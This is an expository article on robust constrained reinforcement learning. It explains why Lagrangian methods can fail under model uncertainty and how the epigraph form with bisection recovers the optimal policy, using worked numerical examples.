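# Epigraph form and bisection in robust constrained reinforcement learning

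## What is a robust constrained decision problem?

In a robust constrained decision problem, a decision maker chooses a rule that determines what to do at each step, without knowing exactly how the environment responds to each action. The rule must keep one long-run cost low and several others below fixed limits for every model in a set of possible models of the environment. Such problems arise in control engineering and in reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies algorithms that learn how to act from the resulting costs or rewards. In a typical case, a self-driving car should drive efficiently and keep a safe distance from obstacles, whatever the weather, the road conditions and the state of its components.

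Researchers have mostly approached these problems with the Lagrangian method, which adds a weighted penalty for each broken limit to the main cost. The epigraph form instead sets a threshold on the main cost and checks whether any policy can meet it together with the other limits. It then searches for the smallest threshold that passes, halving the range of candidates each time (bisection). Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues (2024) developed this approach for robust constrained problems in *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form*, but have since retracted their proof of near-optimality.

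### One known model

A robust constrained decision problem builds on the Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a cost c(s,a) between 0 and 1 for taking action a in state s, a probability distribution μ over starting states, and a transition model P, where P(s′|s,a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy π gives the probability π(s,a) of taking each action a in each state s. It is stationary if those probabilities stay the same at every step.

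The return of a policy is the expected discounted sum of its costs:

J(π,P) = E[ c(s₀,a₀) + γ c(s₁,a₁) + γ² c(s₂,a₂) + … ]

The discount factor γ ∈ [0, 1) makes later costs count for less. Since no single cost exceeds 1, no return can exceed 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ). This bound is the effective horizon H, roughly the number of steps that matter. It is 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99. Lower returns are better here. Much of the literature maximizes rewards instead, but the two conventions differ only by a sign.

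The discussion below uses a small example adapted from a three-state example with rewards in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026). A driver at a junction takes either the first turn or the second. The next state is either a clear road, which has cost 0, or a jammed road, which has cost 1. Both roads lead back to the junction, where the driver chooses again. The first turn leads to the clear road with probability p and to the jammed road with probability 1−p. For the second turn, these probabilities are swapped.

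The driver is on a road at steps 1, 3, 5 and so on. If each trip ends in the jam with probability q, the return is q(γ + γ³ + γ⁵ + …) = qγ/(1−γ²), which is 4.74q when γ = 0.9. Let p be 0.8. Always taking the first turn gives a return of 0.2 × 4.74 = 0.95, and always taking the second gives 0.8 × 4.74 = 3.79.

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds further costs c₁, …, c_N, each with its own return and a limit b₁, …, b_N on that return. Suppose the first turn carries a toll of 1 and the driver's toll return may not exceed 2. The discounted number of visits to the junction is 1 + γ² + γ⁴ + … = 5.26, so a policy that takes the first turn with probability x has a toll return of 5.26x, and x can be at most 0.38. At that value the chance of a jam is 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.38 = 0.572 and the return is 2.71. The best policy randomizes, because always taking the first turn breaks the limit and never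 taking it leaves the chance of a jam at 0.8. Linear programming finds the optimum of a CMDP. The duality gap is zero, meaning that the Lagrangian dual has the same optimal value as the original problem.

### A set of possible models

A robust Markov decision process (RMDP) has no limits on other costs, and it does not assume that P is known. Instead, it uses an uncertainty set U of transition models. The worst-case return of a policy is its largest return under any model in U, and the aim is to minimize this return. The problem can be pictured as a game in which the decision maker commits to a policy and an opponent then picks the model in U that gives that policy the largest return.

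Uncertainty sets often come from data. An engineer can estimate transition probabilities from a finite record and use a confidence region around the estimate as U. If this region contains the true model with probability 95%, then with at least that probability the policy's return under the true model is at least its worst-case return over U.

In the junction example, suppose the driver knows that one turn always leads to the clear road and the other always to the jam, but not which is which. U then has two members, p = 1 and p = 0. A policy that takes the first turn with probability x meets the jam with probability 1−x under the first model and x under the second, so its worst-case return is 4.74 × max(x, 1−x). Always taking the same turn has a worst-case return of 4.74. The best stationary policy takes each turn with probability 1/2 and has a worst-case return of 2.37. Kitamura and colleagues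 search only among stationary Markov policies, for simplicity, although policies with a memory can do better in some robust problems. Here, a driver who chooses the first time by tossing a fair coin, sees which road that turn leads to, and takes the turn to the clear road from then on has a worst-case return of 0.45.

A robust constrained Markov decision process (RCMDP) puts limits and uncertainty together. Write Jₙ(π) for the worst-case return of cost cₙ over U, with c₀ as the main cost. The problem is then:

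minimize J₀(π) over all policies π, subject to Jₙ(π) ≤ bₙ for n = 1, …, N

Its optimal value is J⋆. The problem is a CMDP when U contains a single model, and an RMDP when N = 0. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) defines the same problem in terms of rewards, with a worst-case return for the main reward and another for each constraint.

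The toll limit of 2 still keeps x at or below 0.38 when the driver does not know which turn is the good one, and the best worst-case return rises from 2.37 to 0.62 × 4.74 = 2.94. Here the toll return is the same under both models, but in general each Jₙ is maximized over U separately, and different models may attain the maxima. If the toll fell on the clear road instead of the first turn, one model would be the worst for jams and the other the worst for tolls under any policy other than the fair coin. The definition would count both worst cases even though no single environment could produce them at once.

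Algorithms stop short of the exact optimum, so the usual target is an ε-optimal policy. In an RCMDP this means a policy with J₀(π) ≤ J⋆ + ε and Jₙ(π) ≤ bₙ + ε for every constraint. The second condition allows small violations. With ε = 0.1, a driver with x = 0.39 is ε-optimal even though the toll return is 2.05, above the limit of 2. Kitamura and colleagues point out that anyone who needs the original limits to hold strictly can run the algorithm with bₙ − ε in place of bₙ. The tighter problem has a slightly worse optimum (3.03 instead of 2.94 at the junction, for a toll limit of 1.9), and some policy must still meet its limits.

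### Computing a worst-case return

Improving a policy requires knowing its worst-case return. Computing that return is called robust policy evaluation, and its difficulty depends on the shape of U. For an arbitrary U, the problem is NP-hard, which means, roughly, that no known algorithm solves it quickly in every case.

When the set of models is finite, the largest return of a fixed policy over that set is easy to compute. The return under each model can be found by solving a system of linear equations, and the largest of these is the answer. The work grows in proportion to the number of models.

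Infinite sets need more structure, and a common choice is a ball around a nominal model P, the engineer's best estimate, with distance measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions p and q over next states, the divergence is KL(p‖q) = Σ p(s′) ln(p(s′)/q(s′)), which is zero when they agree and grows as p departs from q. The uncertainty set contains every model whose distribution over next states, for each state and action, lies within some radius of the nominal one. If the nominal model is the junction with p = 0.8, a radius of 0.028 lets the first turn's chance of a jam rise from 0.2 to about 0.3, and the worst-case return of always taking that turn rises from 0.95 to 1.42.

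The KL set has a further property that matters more than its exact shape: the opponent can choose the distribution for one state and action without any effect on the choices available for another. Such a set is state-action rectangular, or (s,a)-rectangular. The weaker property of state rectangularity (s-rectangularity) requires independence only between states, so that the distributions for different actions in the same state may be tied together. (The name comes from geometry, where a rectangle is the set of points whose coordinates can vary independently.)

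The driver's two-model set is state rectangular, because all the uncertainty sits at the junction. It is not state-action rectangular, because if the first turn leads to the jam, the second does not. Treating the turns as independent would add a model in which both lead to the jam, and every policy would then have a worst-case return of 4.74. This illustrates the standard complaint that state-action rectangularity can make the resulting policy far too cautious.

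What rectangularity buys is dynamic programming, the technique of computing long-run costs from one-step updates. For a fixed policy π and a state-action rectangular set, the update is:

Q(s,a) ← c(s,a) + γ max Σ p(s′)V(s′), where V(s′) = Σ π(s′,a′)Q(s′,a′)

The maximum is over the distributions p that U allows for that state and action. V(s′) is the current estimate of the worst-case cost from s′ onwards, and Q(s,a) is the same estimate when starting with action a in state s. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so at γ = 0.9 about 44 passes reduce it by a factor of 100. With a KL ball, the maximization has a nearly explicit solution, in which the worst distribution is proportional to P(s′|s,a) exp(V(s′)/θ) and the radius of the ball determines the single number θ. This distribution shifts probability towards next states with higher estimated cost.

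We can maximize state by state because the separate choices together form a model that belongs to U. Grand-Clément makes this precise by treating the opponent as the decision maker in a second MDP. This MDP has the same states, and its "actions" in each state are the transition probabilities that U allows there. State rectangularity is enough for this argument, provided the opponent chooses once per state for all the agent's actions together.

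The argument fails without rectangularity. In one example, the same unknown p governs the transitions out of two different states, and the worst value of p is 1 in one state and 0 in the other. A state-by-state update would use both values, though no model in the set has both. When returns are measured as costs, the result can therefore exceed the true worst-case return.

### Improving a policy step by step

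Dynamic programming also finds the best policy in an ordinary MDP and in an RMDP with a rectangular set (a convex one, in the state-rectangular case). It no longer works with constraints, because a constraint limits the total cost from the start. The right action in one state then depends on the cost the policy incurs elsewhere, so the states cannot be solved separately. Linear programming, the standard tool for CMDPs, fails because uncertainty about the model destroys the convexity it needs. That leaves policy gradient methods, which start from some policy and repeatedly change its action probabilities a little in the direction that lowers the return.

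For a single model the direction has an explicit formula. The derivative of the return with respect to π(s,a) is H d(s) Q(s,a), where d(s) is the share of discounted time that the policy spends in state s. An action therefore has a large derivative if it is costly in the long run and the policy often visits the state. One update reads:

π ← Proj(π − α∇J(π))

Here α is the learning rate, a small positive number. After the subtraction, the numbers in each state usually no longer sum to 1, so the projection Proj replaces them with the nearest valid probabilities.

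At the junction with p = 0.8 known, the policy starts as a fair coin, taking each turn with probability 0.5. The derivatives are 11.04 for the first turn and 13.89 for the second. With α = 0.01, the subtraction reduces the probabilities to 0.390 and 0.361. These sum to 0.751, so the projection adds the same amount to each, giving 0.514 and 0.486, a slight move towards the better turn.

With several possible models, the worst one can change as the policy changes. The worst-case return is then the maximum of several smooth functions, and it has no gradient at the kinks where one function overtakes another. A subgradient is used instead. It is the slope vector of a linear function that equals the worst-case return at that point and, to first order, does not exceed it nearby. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) gives the rule for worst-case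 returns. If one model is the worst, its gradient is the only subgradient. If several tie, the subgradients are the gradients of all the tied models and every weighted average of them. The update uses any subgradient in place of ∇J(π), so it works wherever one can find a worst-case model, including for finite sets of models, to which dynamic programming generally does not apply.

In the two-model junction, the worst-case return 4.74 × max(x, 1−x) has exactly one kink, at x = 0.5. Its slope is −4.74 before the kink and 4.74 after it. At the kink, both models are equally bad, and every slope from −4.74 to 4.74 is a subgradient, including zero. A point with zero among its subgradients is stationary, meaning that the slopes there give no direction of improvement. In this example, the stationary point is the best stationary policy. With more states at which the models can conflict, a policy can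 be stationary in this sense and still be far from the best.

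## Why can the Lagrangian method fail when the model is uncertain?

A policy gradient step lowers one return and ignores the limits on all the others. The Lagrangian method brings them in by giving each limit bₙ a price λₙ ≥ 0, called a multiplier:

L_λ(π) = J₀(π) + λ₁(J₁(π) − b₁) + … + λ_N(J_N(π) − b_N)

If a policy breaks a limit, raising the matching multiplier makes this sum, the Lagrangian, as large as one likes, so its maximum over λ is infinite. If a policy meets every limit, the maximum is J₀(π), at λ = 0. The constrained problem is therefore the same as:

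J⋆ = min over π of [ max over λ ≥ 0 of L_λ(π) ]

In this form the problem is no easier, because the inner maximum jumps to infinity wherever a policy crosses a limit. The Lagrangian method swaps the two operations:

L⋆ = max over λ ≥ 0 of [ min over π of L_λ(π) ]

Now the multipliers are chosen first, and with λ fixed every policy is allowed. An algorithm can alternate between searching for a policy with a low L_λ and replacing each λₙ with max{λₙ + α(Jₙ(π) − bₙ), 0}. This update raises the multiplier for any limit that the policy broke and lowers the others.

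L⋆ never exceeds J⋆. The optimal policy satisfies every constraint, so the multiplier terms in its Lagrangian are zero or negative, and its Lagrangian is at most J⋆. The minimum of the Lagrangian over all policies is therefore also at most J⋆. The difference J⋆ − L⋆ is the duality gap, and strong duality means that this gap is zero.

For the driver who knows that p = 0.8 and has a toll limit of 2, the Lagrangian is 4.74(0.8 − 0.6x) + λ(5.26x − 2), where x is the probability of taking the first turn. Its minimum is at x = 1 when λ is below 0.54 and at x = 0 when λ is above 0.54. At λ = 0.54 the terms in x cancel, and the Lagrangian is 2.71 for every x. This value is L⋆, and it matches the optimal return found earlier. However, the method doesn't identify the optimal policy, x = 0.38, because it ties with every other x, including those that break the toll limit.

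### Why the swap is exact for a known model

The proof for CMDPs represents a policy by its occupancy measure d(s,a), the share of discounted time that the policy spends in state s taking action a. These shares add up to 1, and the return is H Σ d(s,a)c(s,a). The return is therefore linear in d, although it is generally nonlinear in the action probabilities, because changing the policy in one state changes how often it visits the others.

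Linearity allows the objective and the constraint to merge. With one constraint and one model, as Kitamura and colleagues set out, the Lagrangian is

L_λ(π) = H Σ d(s,a) c′(s,a), where c′(s,a) = c₀(s,a) + λ(c₁(s,a) − b₁/H)

For a fixed λ this is the return of an ordinary MDP with the single cost c′.

The proof also requires the set of possible occupancy measures to be convex, which it is under one fixed model. If two policies have occupancy measures d and d′, some stationary policy has their average as its occupancy measure. In each state, that policy chooses each action with probability proportional to the action's averaged occupancy. The Lagrangian is therefore linear in d over a convex set and linear in λ, so Sion's 1958 minimax theorem guarantees that swapping the minimum and maximum doesn't change the value.

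Each policy can be plotted as a point, with its constraint return J₁ on the horizontal axis and its main return J₀ on the vertical axis. For a CMDP, the points fill a convex region, and J⋆ is the height of its lowest point at or to the left of b₁. Each λ gives a line of slope −λ that touches the region from below, and L⋆ is the greatest height that any of these lines reaches at b₁. If the region is convex, one of the lines touches it at the optimum. If the region's lower edge bulges upwards around the optimum, the lines touch the ends of the bulge and pass below the optimum, leaving a gap between L⋆ and J⋆.

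Model uncertainty breaks both parts of the proof. The worst-case model for the main return, P₀, may differ from the worst-case model for the constraint return, P₁. The same policy then has two occupancy measures, one under each model, so the costs cannot be combined using a single d. Averaging also fails, because the stationary policy that reproduces an average under P₀ may not reproduce the corresponding average under P₁.

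The two-model junction has no duality gap. The driver's Lagrangian is 4.74 × max(x, 1−x) + λ(5.26x − 2), which is convex in x, and its dual value is 2.94, reached at λ = 0.9, which equals J⋆. The arguments above don't prove that strong duality can fail, since that requires a counterexample.

### A problem with a duality gap

*Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* gives a counterexample to strong duality with two states and two actions, and presents it as the first in the literature. The states could represent a robot that is either working or in its charging dock. While working, the robot can carry on or try to dock, and an attempt succeeds with probability q. From the dock, it always returns to work at the next step. The exact value of q is unknown, but it lies between q_min and q_max.

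The main cost is 1 for each step in the dock. The constraint cost is 1 for each step at work, with a limit of H − ρ, so the robot must spend at least ρ discounted steps charging. (The original uses a reward for being in each state, which amounts to the same thing.) The robot starts at work and tries to dock with probability x whenever it is there. Its discounted time in the dock is

γxq / [(1−γ)(1 + γxq)]

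This grows with q, so the worst case for the main cost is q_max, where docking often succeeds, and the worst case for the constraint is q_min, where it rarely does. The uncertainty concerns a single action in a single state, so the uncertainty set is state-action rectangular, the most convenient kind.

Let γ = 0.5, so H = 2, and let q range from 0.25 to 0.75. The worst-case returns are J₀ = 6x/(8 + 3x) and J₁ = 16/(8 + x). Setting ρ = 1/9 limits J₁ to 17/9, or about 1.889. The robot meets this limit if x is at least 8/17, or about 0.47. Docking more often only raises J₀, so the optimum is x = 8/17, where the main return is J⋆ = 0.3.

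For every λ, the Lagrangian L_λ has its minimum at x = 0 or x = 1, because between these ends it rises throughout, falls throughout, or rises and then falls. It equals λ/9 at x = 0 and 6/11 − λ/9 at x = 1. The smaller of these values is largest when they are equal, at λ = 27/11, which gives L⋆ = 3/11, or about 0.273. The gap is 3/110, about 0.027, or 9 percent of the optimal return.

| Policy | x | J₀ | J₁ (limit 1.889) | Lagrangian at λ = 27/11 |
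|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never dock | 0 | 0 | 2.000 | 0.273 |
| Optimum | 0.47 | 0.300 | 1.889 | 0.300 |
| Always try to dock | 1 | 0.545 | 1.778 | 0.273 |

An algorithm that minimizes the Lagrangian at the best multiplier ends up with either a policy that breaks the limit or one that meets it at almost twice the necessary cost. No other multiplier helps, because the optimal policy does not minimize L_λ for any λ.

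For general values, write k for q_max/q_min. As long as some policy can meet the charging requirement,

gap = kρ × [ 1/(1 + (k−1)ρ/H) − (1 + γq_min)/(1 + γq_max) ]

If q_min equals q_max, then k = 1, both fractions are 1, and the gap is zero, as it must be for a CMDP. The gap is also zero at ρ = 0, where never docking is optimal, and at the largest achievable ρ, where always trying to dock is optimal.

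*Rectified Robust Policy Optimization* gives an example of its own version of the formula with the same γ and range of q but with ρ = 1, and reports a gap of 21/22. That figure is wrong because no policy can meet this requirement, which would need x = 8. The largest achievable ρ is 2/9. A gap does exist for any ρ strictly between 0 and 2/9, so the paper's conclusion still holds.

A coin toss shows where the averaging argument fails. Suppose the robot tosses a fair coin before it starts, then either never docks or always tries to. Its expected returns are the averages of the first and last rows of the table, 0.273 and 1.889. The second would meet the limit, with the first below 0.3. Under a known q, some stationary policy achieves the same average. That policy has x = 8/19, about 0.42, for q = 0.75, and x = 8/17, about 0.47, for q = 0.25. No single x achieves the average under both values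 of q. The robot must use 0.47 to charge enough when docking is hard, which raises the first return to 0.3 when docking is easy.

A penalty method can still work when there is a gap. The Lagrangian fails partly because it rewards a policy for staying well below a limit, and a penalty of λ max{J₁ − b₁, 0} removes that reward. In the robot example, this penalty gives the correct optimum for any λ above 2.7. Kitamura and colleagues note that Arnob Ghosh took this approach in 2024 but assumed that a procedure for minimizing the penalized return was available. Finding such a procedure is itself difficult.

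### Conflicting gradients

Even with no duality gap and the right multiplier, an algorithm still has to minimize L_λ over policies. For a CMDP, this problem is an ordinary MDP, which policy gradient methods solve. For an RCMDP, the Lagrangian is a sum of worst-case returns under different models, and policy gradient methods remain the main option.

Kitamura and colleagues proved that these methods can get stuck. According to their Theorem 1, for every discount factor γ above 0 there is an RCMDP, a multiplier and a policy such that the policy is a strict local minimum of the Lagrangian but lies at least 3γH/16 above the global minimum. At γ = 0.9, this gap is at least about 1.69, while no return can exceed 10. Their example uses only one constraint, two models P₁ and P₂, two actions, and four states that are equally likely at the start.

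The real choices are in the first two states, and λ is 1:

- In s₁, action a₁ incurs a constraint cost of 1 and action a₂ a main cost of 1. Both lead to s₂.
- In s₂, both costs are 1 whatever the action. Action a₂ stays in s₂. Action a₁ leads back to s₁ under P₁ but stays in s₂ under P₂.
- In s₃ and s₄ the action makes no difference. These states are there to make P₁ the worst model for the main cost and P₂ the worst for the constraint.

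If a policy always takes a₂, switching it to a₁ in only s₁ or only s₂ leaves the Lagrangian unchanged. Switching in s₁ replaces a main cost of 1 with a constraint cost of 1. Switching in s₂ brings the policy back to s₁ under P₁, but there it still takes a₂ and incurs the same main cost as in s₂.

Switching in both states does lower the Lagrangian. Under P₁, which determines the main return, the policy alternates between s₁ and s₂ and avoids the main cost at every other step. Under P₂, which determines the constraint return, it never comes back to s₁ and incurs the extra constraint cost at most once. At γ = 0.9, the worst-case main return falls from 9.75 to 7.25, while the worst-case constraint return rises only from 9.5 to 9.75, so the Lagrangian drops by 2.25, or γH/4.

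The gradient does not reflect this improvement because it measures the effect of each small change separately. In s₁, the gradient of the main return favours a₁ and the gradient of the constraint return favours a₂ by the same amount. Their sum is the same for both actions, so the projection step returns the policy to where it was. The benefit of changing the policy in both states is roughly proportional to the product of the two changes, which is tiny when both are small.

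So far the policy is only stationary. To make it a strict local minimum, Kitamura and colleagues adjust the costs by a small number δ to favour a₂. A small switch to a₁ then causes a loss proportional to the size of the switch, and near the starting policy this loss outweighs the benefit. Switching fully to a₁ still lowers the Lagrangian by at least γH/4 − 3δH/4. The printed proof sets δ = γ/4, which gives only γH/16, but the construction also allows δ = γ/12, which gives the stated 3γH/16.

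The limit b₁ shifts the Lagrangian by a constant, so it doesn't affect the trap, but it does change which multiplier is best. As b₁ rises from 0 to H, the best λ falls from infinity to 0, and it equals 1 for some b₁ in between. The trap can therefore occur at the best λ, so a better search over λ would not remove it.

The example depends on having two models. Under a single model, the policy would incur the extra constraint cost exactly as often as it avoided the main cost. The example also depends on the uncertainty set not being rectangular. If the opponent could choose the transitions of s₂ independently of those of s₃ and s₄, it would keep the policy in s₂ when maximizing the main return, and the benefit of switching would disappear.

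The paper's 2026 erratum does not affect Theorem 1, because it concerns only Theorem 4 and Corollary 1, which the proof of Theorem 1 does not use. However, Kitamura and colleagues showed in 2026 that two models can create a suboptimal strict local minimum even without constraints, so adding up conflicting gradients is only one of the ways to get stuck.

Both counterexamples were constructed to exhibit the problem, so they are not evidence of how often it occurs. Some evidence comes from the 2024 experiments of Kitamura and colleagues, who used randomly generated problems with five constraints and at most seven states. On problems with a KL uncertainty set, a Lagrangian policy gradient method failed to find a policy that satisfied the constraints. The results are averages over ten random seeds, and they do not show whether the failure came from a duality gap, a local minimum or a poor sequence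 of multipliers.

### Mixtures of policies

In *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2024) built an algorithmic framework on strong duality, which the robot example lacks. They claim the first efficient and provable solution for a class of uncertain environments. The two results are compatible because they concern different sets of policies. Zhang and colleagues consider mixtures, in which the decision maker draws a deterministic policy at random at the start of each episode and follows it until the end.

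Mixtures restore strong duality by making returns linear again. If a mixture uses policy π with probability w(π), its expected return under any one model is Σ w(π)J(π,P), which is linear in the weights w. The largest of these returns over several models is convex in w, which is enough for the swap. The robot's coin toss is such a mixture, and it meets the limit exactly at a main return of 0.273, which is L⋆. Allowing mixtures therefore closes the gap by giving the decision maker more options.

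*Rectified Robust Policy Optimization* objects that this changes the problem, since the usual definition lets a policy randomize its action at every step but does not allow a single random choice between whole policies. With the coin toss, the robot never charges in half of its runs and meets the limit only on average across runs. That may be acceptable for a large fleet, but it is less so for a single robot that must not run flat. However, a stationary policy that meets a limit on expected return can also have bad individual runs.

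Kitamura and colleagues raise a more damaging objection, because it concerns the policy that the algorithm is supposed to output. These methods produce a sequence of policies π⁽¹⁾, …, π⁽ᵀ⁾, and the mixture that draws one of them at random approaches the best mixture as T grows. According to Kitamura and colleagues, Zhang's group and two earlier papers then assume that averaging the policies' action probabilities gives a policy whose return is the average of their returns. This assumption fails even with a single known model, because returns are not linear in the action probabilities.

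In the robot example, averaging "never dock" and "always try to dock" gives the policy with x = 0.5. At q = 0.75, its main return is 0.316, while the average of the two policies' returns is 0.273. The averaged policy meets the charging limit here, but its main return is worse than the stationary optimum of 0.3. Averaged policies are not guaranteed to meet the limits, and those from the Lagrangian method failed to do so in the random problems with five models.

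For a CMDP, the remedy is to average the occupancy measures and recover a policy from the result. In experiments by Kitamura and colleagues, this came close to the optimum on random CMDPs, whereas averaging the policies did not. With several models, a policy has no single occupancy measure to average. The decision maker can still keep the mixture of policies, but this requires storing every policy in the sequence, which is often infeasible when each one is a large neural network.

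Zhang and colleagues report that duality helps only to a point, since combining robustness with constraints creates a structure that prevents a popular class of iterative methods from solving the problem tractably. These methods do work for robustness or constraints alone. The solution Zhang and colleagues propose, as Kitamura and colleagues describe it, assumes an R-contamination uncertainty set, in which the next state follows the nominal model except with a fixed probability R, when the opponent may choose it freely.

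## What is the epigraph form, and why does it have no duality gap?

The duality gap arises because the Lagrangian method swaps the order of a minimization and a maximization. The epigraph form also rewrites the constrained problem, but it only swaps the order of two minimizations, which never changes the optimal value.

The epigraph of a function f is the set of points on or above its graph, or all pairs (x, t) with t ≥ f(x). The height of its lowest point is the minimum of f. In the two-model junction, the worst-case return is 4.74 × max(x, 1−x), so the epigraph is a V-shaped graph and everything above it. Its lowest point, (0.5, 2.37), gives the best policy and its worst-case return. The toll limit excludes every x above 0.38, and the lowest remaining point is (0.38, 2.94).

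So far t is only another name for the cost, but it is useful because we can fix it in advance. Then, instead of asking how low the cost can go, we can ask a yes-or-no question, whether any allowed policy has a cost of at most t.

### From a cost to a threshold

Kitamura and colleagues derive the epigraph form of an RCMDP in a few steps. They begin by adding a variable b₀, the threshold, and turning the objective into one more constraint:

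J⋆ = min over b₀ and π of b₀, subject to J₀(π) ≤ b₀ and Jₙ(π) ≤ bₙ for n = 1, …, N

Any policy that meets the original limits can be paired with any threshold at or above its return J₀(π). The smallest such threshold is J₀(π), so minimizing the threshold gives the same minimum as the original problem. The threshold only has to range from 0 to H, because every return lies between those values.

The objective now looks like any other constraint. All N + 1 inequalities hold exactly when the largest of the differences Jₙ(π) − bₙ is zero or less. This difference is the largest violation:

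Δ(π, b₀) = max over n = 0, …, N of [ Jₙ(π) − bₙ ]

A negative value means that the policy meets every limit, including the threshold, with room to spare.

The remaining step is to minimize over policies first, with the threshold held fixed. Some policy satisfies all the inequalities at b₀ exactly when the best policy does, so only the smallest achievable Δ matters:

Δ⋆(b₀) = min over π of Δ(π, b₀)

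J⋆ = the smallest b₀ in [0, H] with Δ⋆(b₀) ≤ 0

The last line is the epigraph form. The inner problem is to compute Δ⋆(b₀), and the outer problem is to find the smallest threshold that passes. The outer problem is a search over a single number, regardless of the number of states, actions and constraints, and bisection suits it well.

The epigraph form is an old technique, which Kitamura and colleagues describe as common in constrained optimization. They note that earlier work on RMDPs used it within dynamic programming to carry out the update under state rectangularity. Control researchers had also applied it to tasks with safety constraints. The 2024 paper applied it to the RCMDP as a whole.

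### Why the smallest passing threshold is the optimal value

The proof assumes that at least one policy meets the limits. It also requires the minima to exist. They do, because the set of stationary policies is closed and bounded and worst-case returns vary continuously with the action probabilities.

**No threshold b₀ below J⋆ satisfies Δ⋆(b₀) ≤ 0.** Suppose Δ⋆(b₀) ≤ 0. Then some policy π has J₀(π) ≤ b₀ and Jₙ(π) ≤ bₙ for every other n. This policy meets the original limits, so its return J₀(π) is at least J⋆. Therefore b₀ ≥ J₀(π) ≥ J⋆.

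**The threshold b₀ = J⋆ passes.** An optimal policy's objective return equals this threshold and its other returns are within their limits, so its largest violation is zero. The smallest achievable violation is therefore zero or less.

Together, these two facts prove that the smallest passing threshold is J⋆, which is the main claim of Theorem 2 in the paper. Searching for that threshold also requires knowing which way to move after each test, which Lemma 2 establishes.

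**Δ⋆ never rises as the threshold grows.** For a fixed policy, raising b₀ lowers J₀(π) − b₀ and doesn't change the other differences, so Δ(π, b₀) falls or stays the same. If π is the best policy at a threshold b, its violation at a higher threshold b′ is therefore no larger than at b. The best policy at b′ does at least as well as π, so Δ⋆(b′) ≤ Δ⋆(b).

Δ⋆ is zero at J⋆. It is at most zero because some policy meets all the limits with a return of J⋆. If it were negative, some policy would meet all the limits with a return below J⋆, which is impossible because J⋆ is the lowest return of any policy that meets them.

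Δ⋆ is therefore positive at every threshold below J⋆ and zero or negative at every threshold above it, so evaluating its sign once shows which side of the threshold the optimum is on. Although the paper calls Δ⋆ "monotonically decreasing", it can be flat. For example, if the toll limit for the driver who knows that p = 0.8 is lowered from 2 to 0, only the policy that never takes the first turn meets the limit, and its return is 3.79. No policy can have a toll return below 0, so Δ⋆ is zero at every threshold from 3.79 upwards. This is why the epigraph form uses the smallest threshold where Δ⋆ is zero or negative, and not just any threshold where it is zero.

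**Any policy that minimizes Δ at b₀ = J⋆ is optimal.** Its largest violation is zero, so it meets the original limits and its objective return is at most J⋆. No policy that meets the limits has an objective return below J⋆.

The last result is what the Lagrangian method lacked, even with no duality gap. With the toll limit back at 2, every policy of the driver who knows p tied at the best multiplier. At the threshold J⋆ = 2.71, the largest violation is instead

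max{ 4.74(0.8 − 0.6x) − 2.71, 5.26x − 2 }

As x grows, the objective term falls and the toll term rises. Both are zero at x = 0.38, up to rounding, and at any other x one of them is positive. This point is therefore the only minimizer, and it is the optimal policy.

These arguments don't use convexity, linearity in an occupancy measure, or any property of the uncertainty set, such as rectangularity. They would also hold for deterministic policies or policies with memory, provided the minima exist and J⋆ is defined as the best value in that class. The 2026 erratum doesn't affect them, because it concerns how to solve the inner problem and neither proof depends on that.

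The epigraph form also lets us check whether any policy meets all the original limits. At b₀ = H, the objective constraint always holds, so Δ⋆(H) is positive exactly when no such policy exists.

### Three policies that cannot be mixed

An example with three policies shows how the epigraph form handles a case where the Lagrangian fails. The decision maker must choose A, B or C and cannot mix them. "Violation" below means the constraint return minus its limit. A exceeds the limit, and B and C meet it.

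| Policy | Cost | Violation | Δ at b₀ = 5 | Δ at b₀ = 6 | Δ at b₀ = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 10 | −1 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| C | 6 | −0.1 | 1 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Smallest (Δ⋆) | | | 1 | 0 | −0.1 |

The optimum is C, with an objective value of 6. The Lagrangians of the three policies are λ for A, 10 − λ for B and 6 − 0.1λ for C. Their minimum is largest at λ = 5, where A and B both give 5 and C gives 5.5. The dual value is therefore 5, and the duality gap is 6 − 5 = 1.

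C is not a minimizer at any other multiplier either, because it matches or beats A only if λ is at least 5.45 and B only if λ is at most 4.44. The method selects A when λ is below 5, which breaks the limit, and B when λ is above 5, which has a cost 4 higher than necessary.

The epigraph form avoids this problem. At threshold 5, A exceeds the constraint by 1 and C exceeds the threshold by 1, so the threshold fails. Threshold 6 passes, and C is the only minimizer. Threshold 7 passes by a margin of 0.1, so the search can go lower.

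We can explain the difference by plotting the policies as points again, now with violation on the horizontal axis. The Lagrangian method finds only points that a straight line can touch from below. At C's violation of −0.1, the line through A and B has height 5.5. C is above it, at height 6, so any line that touches C must pass above A or B.

The epigraph form uses a right-angled corner instead of a line. A threshold b₀ defines the region where violation is at most zero and cost is at most b₀, and Δ⋆(b₀) ≤ 0 means that this region contains a policy. If Δ⋆ is positive, it measures how far both edges must move outwards before the region contains a policy. If it is negative, its size is how far they can move inwards before the region loses its last one. Lowering b₀ moves the top edge down until it reaches the last policy in the region, which is C at cost 6. The corner can reach into a dent that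 a straight line would bridge.

If we can mix policies, choosing A and B with probability 1/2 each gives an average cost of 5 and an average violation of 0, which meets the limit. This lowers the optimum from 6 to 5. The dual value was already 5, so the duality gap disappears, as it did with the robot's coin toss. In a CMDP, some stationary policy always achieves such an average. With several models, there may be no such policy, and the problem can then resemble the one with three separate policies.

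The epigraph form gives the right answer with or without mixing. With mixing, Δ⋆ is (5 − b₀)/6 for thresholds b₀ between 0 and 11, a straight line that reaches zero at 5. Without mixing, Δ⋆ is 1 up to threshold 5, falls to −0.1 by 6.1, stays there until 10.1, and falls to −1 by 11.

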